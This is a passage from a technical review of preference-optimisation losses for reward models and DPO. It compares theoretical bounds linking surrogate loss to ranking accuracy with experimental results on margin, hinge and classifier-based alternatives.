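By the ln 2 bound, a logistic loss of 0.01 limits the error rate to 1.4%, whatever the model class. Mohri and Zhong write in their abstract that minimising the surrogate loss "to zero can leave the true ranking error arbitrarily high", and their summary for general readers describes a model that can "appear to perform perfectly on the surrogate" while ranking responses incorrectly (Mohri and Zhong). Their proof does not establish either claim for the logistic loss. In the proof, the estimation error approaches zero while the loss itself stays near 0.693, the value for a model that has learned nothing.

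The tie convention simplifies the proof, but the result does not depend on it. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) includes a version of the theorem that counts a tie as half an error, and the same argument then gives an unavoidable shortfall of 50% instead of 100%. Replacing the zero function with a model that ranks the pair wrongly by a tiny amount restores the 100%. If the model's score difference is 0.01 in the wrong direction, its loss is 0.6982, at most 0.01 above the best in the class, and it is wrong under any tie rule. This works whenever the class contains models that strictly rank the pair in each order.

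The requirement that one Γ hold for every distribution of pairs matters more, because it allows the proof to put all the data on the worst pair and to choose a different pair for each ε. In a real dataset, such pairs can lower accuracy only in proportion to how common they are. If the network cannot separate 2% of pairs, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. The average loss rises by only about 0.014, so the errors would be easy to miss. Annotators often disagree about responses that differ only in wording, and when they do, choosing the less preferred response lowers accuracy only slightly. The risk is greater when a small change in the text decides which response is right, such as one wrong digit in a calculation.

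The theorem applies to language models only if they satisfy its first assumption, that a single limit holds for the score differences of every model in the class. Continuity of each model does not guarantee such a limit, although Mohri and Zhong write that language models satisfy the assumption because they are continuous functions. Multiplying a network's scores by 1,000 leaves it continuous and makes every difference 1,000 times larger. The examples in the abstention paper all have bounded weights. If the weights of a linear scorer have norm at most $W$, its scores for two responses differ by at most $W$ times the distance between their features, and Mao and colleagues derive a similar limit for networks with one hidden layer. The assumption therefore suits networks whose weights are explicitly limited, and perhaps those that training keeps close to a starting point.

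Text with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allows only finitely many pairs of responses. By the second assumption, some model separates each pair by a positive amount. There is therefore a smallest such amount, and the first assumption fails for any ε below it. A useful bound could then exist in principle, though it would be very weak if that smallest amount were tiny.

### When low loss is enough

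Mohri and Zhong prove that the loss can be made arbitrarily close to zero on finitely many pairs if annotators are unanimous on each pair and some language model in the class always gives the preferred response the higher logit (a score from which the model computes probabilities). The proof also assumes that multiplying all logits by any positive number gives another model in the class. If a pair's logits differ by δ, multiplying them by α makes the log-probabilities differ by αδ. The reference model's log-probabilities stay fixed, so increasing α makes the DPO score difference arbitrarily large on every pair, and the loss approaches zero.

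The ln 2 bound already shows that the error must vanish as the loss approaches zero. If there are 10,000 equally common pairs, a single wrong ranking adds at least $\ln 2/10{,}000$, about 0.00007, to the average loss, so any model with a lower loss ranks every pair correctly. The new theorem adds that such a low loss is attainable.

These conditions cannot hold together with those of the negative theorem, because scaling the scores without limit exceeds any common bound on their differences. The conditions are realistic for a training set with one vote per pair and a large network that can memorise it. They do not help with new prompts or with pairs on which annotators disagree.

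### Requiring a minimum margin

Mohri and Zhong first restore the guarantee by allowing only models that separate every pair by at least a margin γ. For DPO, this separation is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, before multiplication by β, so |Δ| is always at least βγ. The class must also contain models that separate each pair by exactly γ in either direction.

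Consider a pair on which a share η of annotators, more than half, prefer the first response. A model that ranks it wrongly has Δ at or below −βγ, and its expected loss is lowest at −βγ itself. Another model in the class has Δ equal to +βγ. Since

$$\ln(1+e^{s}) - \ln(1+e^{-s}) = s,$$

the wrong ranking costs at least $(2\eta-1)\,\beta\gamma$ more than the right one. The accuracy lost is $2\eta-1$, so averaging over pairs gives

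$$\text{shortfall within the class} + M_{\text{acc}} \le \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\big(\text{estimation error} + M_{\text{loss}}\big).$$

With β at 0.1 and γ at 5, the coefficient is 2. If the gaps are zero and the estimation error is 0.02, the shortfall is at most four percentage points, whereas a square-root bound would allow 20. This tighter bound requires a strong restriction on the models. Relative to the reference model, the policy must change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at least $e^5$, about 148. Its predicted probabilities therefore cannot lie between 38% and 62%, even for pairs on which annotators are evenly split.

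Continuous networks cannot meet the margin requirement if their ranking of two responses ever changes. Suppose a network prefers response A for one prompt and response B for another. As the input moves continuously from the first prompt to the second, the difference between the two scores must pass through zero, which violates the margin. Decision trees and networks with rounded outputs avoid this because their scores can jump.

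Because text is discrete, a network's output might in principle also jump between responses, but giving each response a single score creates another obstacle by limiting how many responses can be kept a fixed distance apart. If all scores lie between −10 and 10 and must differ by at least 0.5, each prompt can have at most 41 responses.

Mohri and Zhong overstate their theorems when they describe a margin as necessary for consistency. Their negative result rules out only classes that cannot separate certain pairs by more than a negligible amount, and it does not require every model in the class to keep its scores apart. Mao and colleagues restored a guarantee without such a margin by letting the model decline to rank pairs closer than a chosen distance, for a fixed penalty per pair. If the class can separate the remaining pairs by up to 0.5, the bound for the hinge loss has a coefficient of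 2, although individual models may still give those pairs nearly equal scores.

### Shifting the loss instead

A softer repair leaves the class alone and changes the loss. With β set to 1, the margin-shifted logistic loss on a recorded vote is

$$-\ln\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) = \ln\big(1+e^{\gamma-\Delta}\big),$$

where Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's. A model now has to put the winner ahead by γ before the loss falls to ln 2. If it ranks the pair wrongly or ties it, the loss is at least $\ln(1+e^{\gamma})$, so

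$$\text{error rate} \le \frac{\text{shifted loss}}{\ln(1+e^{\gamma})}.$$

At γ = 0, this reduces to the ln 2 bound. Mohri and Zhong subtract the best values in the class from both sides to get a class-relative bound with an extra term, the margin approximation gap. This gap is how far the bound stays above the lowest error rate even when the model is the best possible for each pair.

The gap between the bound and the error rate vanishes if annotators are unanimous and the model can rank every pair correctly and scale its scores without limit. When annotators disagree, the gap remains whatever the network's capacity. If the loss is convex, its values at margins Δ and −Δ average at least its value at zero, so the bound is never less than twice the minority's share. On a 75–25 split, for example, the bound is at least 50% at any margin, although the lowest possible error rate is 25%.

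The shifted loss also no longer corresponds to a KL divergence, because $\sigma(\Delta-\gamma)$ and $\sigma(-\Delta-\gamma)$ add up to less than one and so are not the probabilities of the two possible votes. With γ at 1, the loss on a pair with a 75–25 vote split is lowest at a Δ of about 1.78. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with that score difference gives the majority's choice a probability of 86% instead of 75%. The model ranks the pair correctly but is overconfident, which matters if reinforcement learning will use the scores.

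The best margin depends on how far apart a model can put its scores. Suppose that annotators are unanimous, score differences can reach $K$ and the estimation error in the shifted loss is $e$. Mohri and Zhong's approximation for the best margin, again with β at 1, is $K+\ln(e/K)$. For $K$ = 20 and $e$ = 0.02, this gives a margin of about 13 and lowers the bound on the error rate from 2.9% to 0.16%. This comparison favors the margin, because the shifted loss penalizes a wrong ranking far more heavily, which makes the same $e$ harder to reach. For $K$ = 2, the formula gives a negative number, and adding a margin makes the bound worse.

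### Logistic and hinge losses compared

For yes-or-no classification, the hinge loss has a better guarantee than the logistic loss because its bound has no square root. Mao and colleagues prove that the square-root rate holds for smooth losses in general.

Giving each response a single score can reverse this ranking. *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* (2012) studies data in which each item is labelled good or bad, and accuracy is the share of good-bad pairs in which the good item scores higher. For unrestricted score functions, minimising the logistic loss on these pairs also leads to the highest accuracy. The good and bad items come independently from two distributions, which is the condition Pukdee and colleagues gave for the Bradley-Terry model to hold exactly. Uematsu and Lee proved in 2017 that the hinge loss fails in the same setting.

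The hinge loss can fail to recover the order that most annotators prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a to b, 55% prefer b to c, and about 65% prefer a to c, which fits the Bradley-Terry model. The logistic loss recovers the order a, b, c. For each pair alone, the hinge loss is smallest when the preferred response scores 1 point higher. But if a scores 1 point above b and b scores 1 point above c, then a scores 2 points above c, and the votes for c over a add too much loss. The total loss is smallest when a scores 1 point above both b and c, which ties b and c even though most annotators prefer b. Raising the hinge loss to a power above 1 makes it consistent.

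Mohri and Zhong compare such powers for models that cannot separate scores by more than $K$. Their measure is the shifted loss at the largest allowed difference, $K$, divided by the shifted loss at a tie. If the loss is $\max(0, 1-\Delta)^k$ before the shift and γ is larger than $K$, the ratio is

$$\left(1-\frac{K}{1+\gamma}\right)^k.$$

The ratio is below one, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. They therefore rank the cubic hinge loss ahead of the squared hinge loss, and both ahead of the logistic loss. The ratio is also the lowest error bound when annotators are unanimous. The table gives that bound for a margin of 3 and $K = 2$, along with the lowest bound for a 75–25 split.

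| Loss | Lowest error bound, unanimous annotators | Lowest error bound, 75–25 split |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 43% | 73% |
| Hinge | 50% | 75% |
| Squared hinge | 25% | 75% |
| Cubic hinge | 12.5% | 80% |

The claimed order holds in the first column and reverses in the second. A steep loss rewards a wide margin on the majority's votes but penalises it even more on the minority's. The ordering is therefore a result about unanimous data. Even when it holds, a smaller bound does not mean that the trained model will be more accurate.

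A larger margin also does not help once γ exceeds $K$. By Mohri and Zhong's formula, the ratio for powers of the hinge loss rises to one for large margins, although they write that it decays to zero. With the logistic loss and no margin, the bound in the first column would be 18%. The shift has no effect for the exponential loss, because it multiplies every loss by $e^{\gamma}$, which cancels.

### Scaling the margin to the difference between responses

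A fixed margin asks the model to separate two paraphrases as widely as a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong's alternative, Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO), replaces it with $\tau\, d(y_w,y_l)$, where $d$ is a distance between the two responses and τ is a scale factor:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\Delta-\tau\, d(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

The distance $d$ between two responses might be the distance between their embeddings, the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, or the difference between their scores from a stronger reward model. If the two responses have the same meaning, $d$ is zero and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

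Mohri and Zhong's theorem for SA-DPO covers a slightly different loss, which divides each pair's term by the loss at a tie and so gives pairs with a large margin less weight than SA-DPO does. For the logistic loss, the coefficient in the bound for a uniform margin cannot exceed 1/ln 2, or 1.44, although Mohri and Zhong argue that it explodes because a uniform margin has to suit the most similar pair. The practical case for variable margins is stronger, since requiring a wide gap between paraphrases trains the model on a preference that annotators may not have.

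### What the experiments found

Mohri and Zhong compared DPO, SA-DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO with a fixed margin and no reference model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller preference dataset. Both experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. SimPO's margin was 0.7, the best value in a search, and SA-DPO's margin averaged 0.7 as well.

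The researchers split the test pairs at the median distance in meaning. For UltraFeedback, they also looked at the 20% of pairs they considered most ambiguous. The accuracies below are means over five runs.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, most ambiguous | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
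| Argilla, distinct responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO came first in every row. Its lead over DPO was about two points except on the most ambiguous pairs, where it was 11 points. That larger lead is harder to interpret. The description suggests that these pairs all belong to the similar half, where SA-DPO's overall lead was 1.8 points. If they do, SA-DPO was less accurate than DPO on the rest of that half, by about half a point if the ambiguous pairs are 20% of the similar half, or about four points if they are 20% of all test pairs.

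On the Qwen2.5 models, the score difference exceeded a target margin for 58.0% of pairs with DPO, 63.0% with SimPO and 72.3% with SA-DPO. Accuracy, averaged over the two Argilla rows, rose from about 75% with DPO to 77% with SA-DPO. The share of pairs that met the margin rose by 14 points while accuracy rose by only two, so most of the change came from widening the gap on pairs that DPO already ranked correctly. A margin loss trains a model to widen that gap, so the increase is weak evidence that the rankings have improved.

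Qwen2.5 models trained with DPO and with SA-DPO each answered the same 200 held-out conversational prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, preferred SA-DPO's answer 58.5% of the time. With 200 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 65%. This is some evidence that SA-DPO produces better output than DPO, but it comes from one automated judge, and the test did not include SimPO.

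Mohri and Zhong ran two smaller experiments to test the theory more directly. In the first, they trained Llama 3 on 100 artificial pairs of near-synonyms. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. They attribute the difference to SA-DPO's relaxed margin. But SA-DPO's loss is never lower than DPO's for the same scores, so the relaxed margin alone cannot explain the result. SA-DPO also ended with a wider average gap between the synonyms (6.3 against 1.7), the opposite of what the method is meant to produce.

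The second experiment used human comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and a margin of 1. Final accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for the cubic hinge loss, which matches the predicted order. Annotators often disagree, so 99.7% is implausible on new comparisons, and the figures probably measure how closely each model fitted its training pairs.

None of these results can confirm or refute the negative theorem, which concerns the worst distribution of pairs. DPO's accuracy of 72% to 77% on the main test sets shows only that these datasets are far from that worst case. The gains for SA-DPO are consistent with margins being useful, but a comparison with fixed-margin DPO is needed to separate the benefit of having a margin from that of adapting it. A direct test would be to find pairs that the network can barely separate and check whether models with nearly the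 lowest loss in the class misrank them.

The closest evidence comes from the abstention paper, where Mao and colleagues trained an image network with the exponential loss to rank photographs by the numerical order of their category labels. The network misranked 8.3% of test pairs. Their reported results for different abstention settings imply that it misranked about 11% of the closest 7% of pairs, compared with 8% of the rest.

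## Training experiments that measure loss and accuracy together

The bounds limit how low accuracy can be at a given loss, but they don't predict what happens in an ordinary training run. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that DPO steadily lowered its loss on human comparisons, yet the trained models still misranked most of the pairs they had misranked at the start. These results are consistent with the bounds because the researchers measured outright accuracy, which compares the policy's own probabilities for the two responses. The DPO loss depends instead on how those probabilities have changed from the reference model's, which is what relative accuracy measures.

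### DPO and outright accuracy

Chen and colleagues first tested 14 openly available models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. They tested the Zephyr and Tulu 2 model families both before and after DPO training.

| Dataset | Zephyr before DPO | Zephyr after DPO | Tulu 2 before DPO | Tulu 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test pairs | 46.2% | 46.5% | 46.7% | 46.1% |
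| SHP, test pairs | 23.5% | 23.4% | 23.4% | 23.4% |
| AlpacaFarm | 41.5% | 42.1% | 41.9% | 42.1% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 78.9% | 79.6% | 77.8% | 77.7% |

None of the changes exceeds 0.7 percentage points. Most of the accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, largely because annotators tend to prefer longer responses, which are less probable. Correcting for length raises accuracy to between 49% and 52% on HH-RLHF and to about 95% on the synthetic dataset, but DPO again makes little difference. On UltraFeedback, a model was scored as correct only if it put all four responses to a prompt in the right order, so the results there, between 1% and 4%, aren't pairwise accuracies. Guessing would get the order right 4.2% of the time.

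Chen and colleagues calculated the outright accuracy of the ideal policy to find out how much better a perfectly trained model could do. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio by $\left(\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\right)^{1/\beta}$. They took η from AlpacaFarm, which records four votes per pair, and tried five values of β between 0.01 and 10. The ideal version of Zephyr would rank a median of 99% of the pairs correctly across the five values, while the real model ranked 42% correctly. Across the four preference-trained models, with and without the length correction, this gap ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points.

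The gap overstates how badly DPO optimises its own loss. The ideal policy has learned from the votes on these pairs, while the real models may never have seen them, so part of the gap is an ordinary failure to generalise. The same four votes determine both η and the correct answer, which forces the ideal accuracy towards 100% as β shrinks. The figures for large β are hard to reconcile with the formula. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote, which the calculation treats as 99.9%, can only double the odds of the preferred response. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy for Zephyr is 90%, although its reference model ranks only 41.5% of the pairs correctly. For the 90% to be right, the reference model would have to favour the wrong response by less than a factor of two in nearly half of all pairs. This is implausible for whole responses, because one extra word can halve a response's probability.

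Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the loss on held-out pairs usually reached its minimum after one pass through the data. By the time a model reached that minimum, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the rankings the reference model got wrong. Training had mostly widened the score difference on pairs the policy already ranked correctly.

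### The loss needed to reverse a ranking

A short calculation explains why so few rankings change. Let

$$c = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)},$$

which is positive when the reference model favours the losing response. The DPO score difference is then

$$\Delta = \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} + \beta c.$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly outright when the first term is at least zero, which means that Δ is at least βc. Since the loss falls as Δ grows, this is the same as requiring

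$$\text{loss} \le -\ln\sigma(\beta c).$$

Relative accuracy only requires Δ to be positive, which means the loss must be below ln 2, whatever the reference model's probabilities are. With β = 0.1, the two thresholds are as follows.

| Reference model's odds of loser against winner | c | Loss needed for a correct relative ranking | Loss needed for a correct outright ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 22,000 | −10 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
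| Even | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 to 1 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 22,000 to 1 | 10 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 10 trillion to 1 | 30 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The 4-to-1 row matches the earlier invented example in which the reference model was more likely to write B. Policy 1's loss of 0.645 on that pair was low enough for a correct relative ranking but not for a correct outright one. The odds in the last row are not extreme for whole responses. If the winner is 30 words longer than the loser and each extra word has a probability of 37%, the reference model favours the loser by about those odds. Chen and colleagues found that the pairs hardest to reverse were substantially longer than the easy ones.

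A wrong outright ranking can even be optimal under the DPO loss. When annotators disagree, the best Δ is the log-odds of their preference. In the last row, reversing the outright ranking takes a Δ of 3, which corresponds to 95% agreement. If only 80% of annotators prefer the longer response, a perfectly trained policy still gives the shorter one the higher probability.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to achieving high outright accuracy, and their formula supports this. The result doesn't contradict the bounds on the loss, because those bounds concern the sign of Δ.

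Under some variants of DPO, a model can reach zero loss and still rank a pair wrongly. Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses a squared loss, which is zero when training has multiplied the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by exactly $e^{1/(2\tau)}$, for a chosen constant τ. With τ at 0.1, that factor is about 148. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model favours the loser by more than this factor, a model with zero loss still gives the loser the higher probability.

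Later results on relative accuracy look quite different. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained DPO-style reward models that ranked 78% to 84% of held-out pairs correctly, depending on the base model. The pairs came from a different dataset and the base models are newer, so the figures don't isolate the effect of changing the measure. But they show that models trained with the DPO loss can learn relative rankings that carry over to new pairs.

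### Eight losses on one dataset

Other experiments keep the data fixed and change the loss. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on about 80,000 preference pairs with each of eight losses, then scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark that measures preference accuracy on ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. In the table, Δ is the winner's score minus the loser's, and γ, m, T and t are constants.

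| Loss | Formula for one vote | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | $-\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| Logistic with temperature | $-\ln\sigma(\Delta/T)$ | 93.7 | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 |
| Focal | $-(1-\sigma(\Delta))^\gamma\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
| Focal with penalty | $-(1-2\max(\sigma(\Delta)-\tfrac12,0))^\gamma\ln\sigma(\Delta)$ | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 |
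| Hinge | $\max(0,\,m-\Delta)$ | 93.3 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 |
| Tempered logarithm | $\frac{1-\sigma(\Delta)^{1-t}}{1-t}$ with $t<0$ | 92.9 | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 |
| Squared margin | $(\Delta-m)^2$ | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Cross-entropy | $-\ln\sigma(r_w)-\ln(1-\sigma(r_l))$ | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary logistic loss is the best overall. It has the highest average, but it comes first in none of the four categories, and five of the seven alternatives are within 0.9 points of its average. The table has no error bars, but the temperature variant gives a rough idea of how much the scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the training target. A network can compensate for the temperature T by multiplying all its outputs by the same constant, so the losses with and without T have the same ideal rankings. Their averages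 differ by only 0.1 points, but their Chat scores differ by 1.5.

One reason for the similar results is that, for every loss in the table except cross-entropy, a positive Δ gives a lower loss than a negative one of the same size. On a single pair, the loss is therefore always lower when Δ favours the majority than when it favours the minority by the same margin. The losses differ in their other effects. The squared margin loss penalises a winning margin that is too large, and its ideal Δ is $m(2\eta-1)$, which is proportional to the size of the majority. The focal losses reduce the weight of pairs that the model already ranks correctly. The tempered logarithm greatly reduces the influence of confident mistakes. At $t=0$, it becomes the average-probability objective that Lambert warns against, and Liu and colleagues went further by making $t$ negative. The model's probabilities should then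 be badly overconfident, yet its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice among most of these losses. With the logistic loss, the same Gemma model scored 88.1 after training on an older collection of 700,000 pairs, 92.6 on the 378,000 pairs that Liu and colleagues started from, and 93.8 on the 80,000 they kept. They later learned that about 5,000 training prompts might overlap with RewardBench. Retraining without those prompts, and with a small validation set to decide when to stop, raised the score to 94.3. This half-point gain is larger than the logistic loss's lead over any of the three next-best losses.

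The comparison covers only accuracy, and only on one benchmark. It can't show whether the models with the lowest logistic loss on new pairs were also the most accurate.

### A classifier that only has to get the order right

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) bases its alternative to the logistic loss on order consistency, the idea that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. The ranking cannot be checked against the true reward, which nobody observes, so the practical target is agreement with the annotators' votes, which is preference accuracy.

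Sun and colleagues assume that annotators are more likely to choose the better response when the difference in true reward is larger, and prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the votes also puts most pairs in the true order. But for a model that agrees with 99% of the votes, the theorem guarantees at most 60% agreement with the true order, and only if annotators are right about 97% of the time on nearly every pair. A simpler argument works better here because it allows noisier votes. As long as annotators are right more often than not on each pair, the ranking that agrees with the most votes is the true one.

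Since accuracy has no useful gradient, Sun and colleagues still need a surrogate. They break up the pairs, train a classifier to predict from a single response whether it won or lost its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. Any off-the-shelf classifier works, including decision trees, which don't fit easily into the paired structure of the Bradley-Terry loss. With unlimited data and a flexible model, the score becomes the log-odds that a response beats a random rival to the same prompt, which again gives the Borda ranking. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and all responses to a prompt face rivals from the same distribution, the scores rank that prompt's responses correctly, although the distances between scores are still wrong.

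The experiments covered more than 12,000 training runs. Sun and colleagues generated responses to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. An existing reward model simulated the annotators, with random errors added so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong. The researchers then used 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons to train three kinds of reward model on fixed numerical representations of the responses. These were a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. To evaluate each model, they had it choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt and measured how much its choice improved the score from the existing reward model, without the added errors.

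The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry networks, and their performance fell less as label errors became more common. They also did better at every dataset size tested. But the Bradley-Terry networks did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

A failure of the Bradley-Terry assumption cannot explain the classifiers' advantage, because Sun and colleagues' simulated annotators followed that model exactly. They chose the better response with a probability equal to the logistic function of a multiple of the reward difference, so the logistic loss targeted the right scores. The classifiers must have gained from something else, such as lower sensitivity to noise in a finite sample. The test also measures only which of 500 responses a model ranks first, so a model can improve on it without ranking more pairs correctly.

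Sun and colleagues also paired responses to different prompts. Two responses from one model to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so it is hard to judge which is better. In one of the paper's theoretical examples, annotators label 67.5% of such pairs correctly, and this rises to 77.8% if the rewards are spread twice as widely. Pairs from different prompts differ more in quality on average, and training on them improved the results, mainly when the same-prompt responses were very similar. However, the simulated annotator could score any response on one scale, while people might find it much harder to compare responses to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem.

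### Two opposite results for the same loss

If the neural classifier uses the standard cross-entropy loss, its training objective is the one in the last row of the table of eight losses. That objective scored 4.7 points below the next worst, mainly because it scored only 74.9 on ordinary chat, although it came first on safety. A reader can often judge whether a response is safe without seeing the alternative. In ordinary chat, a good response may lose to a better one, and the classifier must then treat the good response as bad.

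Differences in label noise may explain part of the disagreement. Another reward model, ArmoRM, labeled nearly three-quarters of the pairs that Liu and colleagues used. It scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring response became the winner and the lowest-scoring the loser. Such labels are consistent and the differences within pairs are large, so they resemble the low-noise conditions in which Sun and colleagues found the Bradley-Terry loss superior. But Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned an entire 27-billion-parameter network and measured accuracy, while Sun and colleagues trained small models on fixed representations and measured the quality of the top choice. Adding known amounts of label noise to the Skywork data and repeating both losses would separate the effect of noise from these other differences.

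### Recent reward models

In a more recent comparison, Nikulkov trained reward models on 90% of the pairs in a cleaned version of the Skywork data and tested them on the other 10%. The base models were six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. Normally, the loss uses only the score that a reward model gives at the end of a response. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modeling (TCRM), keeps the logistic loss on that final score and adds two penalties that pull the score at every earlier point in the response towards the next score and towards the final one, so that each earlier score becomes a forecast of the final score.

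| Base model | Logistic loss, full responses | TCRM, full responses | DPO-style, full responses | Logistic loss, first halves only | TCRM, first halves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 78.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 83.0% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 82.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 84.4% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

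The added penalties made almost no difference to accuracy on full responses, even though they greatly improved the models' ability to judge a response from its first half. Across all seven base models, the change in full-response accuracy ranged from −0.6 to +0.4 points. Differences this small may well be due to chance, since two reported runs of what appears to be the same TCRM setup on Llama differed by 0.4 points (92.5% and 92.1%).

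Much heavier penalties did lower accuracy. When Nikulkov used only the penalty that pulls each score towards the next one, accuracy on Llama fell from 92.6% without it to 91.9% at a weight of 1 and 87.3% at a weight of 10. The penalty that pulls each score towards the final one lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 92.7% at a weight of 0.01, 88.3% at 0.1 and 72.8% at 1. A modified loss can therefore have little effect on the final ranking over a wide range of settings, then quickly make it worse beyond that range.

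The DPO-style models were 6 to 11 points less accurate than those trained with the logistic loss on a separate score. Nikulkov also trained the DPO-style models with different software and a learning rate 20 times lower, so the gap can't be attributed solely to using the policy's probabilities as the score.

Accuracies above 90% are also specific to this dataset. In Nikulkov's tests with Llama 3.1 8B, a reward model trained and tested on UltraFeedback reached 81.1%, and one trained and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons reached 72.2%. These differences between datasets are much larger than those among the leading losses, and probably reflect how consistent the labels are and how much the two responses in a pair differ, as well as how well the model has learned.

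### Why held-out loss can rise while accuracy holds steady

Continued training can improve a model's rankings while raising its loss on new pairs, because it keeps widening the score differences even on pairs already in the right order. For example, increasing the size of the score difference Δ from 3 to 4 on a new pair lowers the loss by only 0.03 if the vote agrees with the model, but raises it by 0.97 if the vote disagrees.

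The table below shows an invented training run. To keep the arithmetic simple, Δ has the same size on every pair at a given checkpoint, and only its sign varies. Accuracy on the training pairs rises from 78% at the first checkpoint to 99% at the last.

| Checkpoint | Size of Δ | Training loss | Held-out accuracy | Held-out loss | Held-out loss after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 75% | 0.562 | 0.562 |
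| 2 | 2 | 0.37 | 77% | 0.587 | 0.539 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 78% | 0.709 | 0.527 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.06 | 78% | 0.898 | 0.527 |

Stopping at the lowest held-out loss selects checkpoint 1, although checkpoint 3 ranks three more pairs per hundred correctly. By checkpoint 4, the held-out loss is above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every response the same score, even though the rankings have not deteriorated.

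The last column gives the loss after dividing all of a checkpoint's scores by the constant that minimizes its held-out loss, which is about 2.4 for checkpoint 3. Rescaling leaves every ranking unchanged, and the adjusted loss improves along with accuracy. In a real network, the score differences vary from pair to pair, so the adjusted loss also depends on whether the model is less confident about the pairs it ranks incorrectly. If the adjusted loss rises while accuracy stays level, the score differences have become a worse guide to which rankings are correct.

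Sun and colleagues give a theoretical reason why score differences on easy pairs are hard to learn. They prove that neural reward models can recover the true preference probabilities as comparisons accumulate, but an error in a probability $p$ must be divided by roughly $p(1-p)$ to get the error in Δ. Changing $p$ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes Δ by 0.04, while changing it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes Δ by 0.70. Votes on easy pairs therefore provide little information about the size of the score difference. In their theorem, they also cap the penalty for a single confident mistake, because the ordinary KL divergence has no upper limit.

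The DPO runs of Chen and colleagues show part of this pattern. Held-out loss started to rise while outright accuracy on the training pairs was still improving, and most of the improvement came well after that point. This is weak evidence for training longer, because a model that memorised its training pairs would produce the same result. Justifying a later checkpoint requires evidence from accuracy on pairs the model has not seen.

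### Choosing a checkpoint

The best stopping point depends on how the scores will be used. For picking the best of several responses, held-out accuracy is a better guide than unadjusted loss. Reinforcement learning with a fixed β also depends on the scale of the scores, so one can either choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss or, if a later one ranks responses better, rescale its scores before using them. DPO scores cannot be rescaled after training because they are the policy's own probabilities relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, increasing Δ from 1 to 4 means the policy has changed the odds between two responses by a factor of $e^{40}$ instead of $e^{10}$.

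Accuracy is also a coarse measure. On 1,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than many of the differences in accuracy between loss functions or neighbouring checkpoints. Testing two checkpoints on the same pairs reduces the uncertainty in their difference. The loss can reveal smaller changes, but a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

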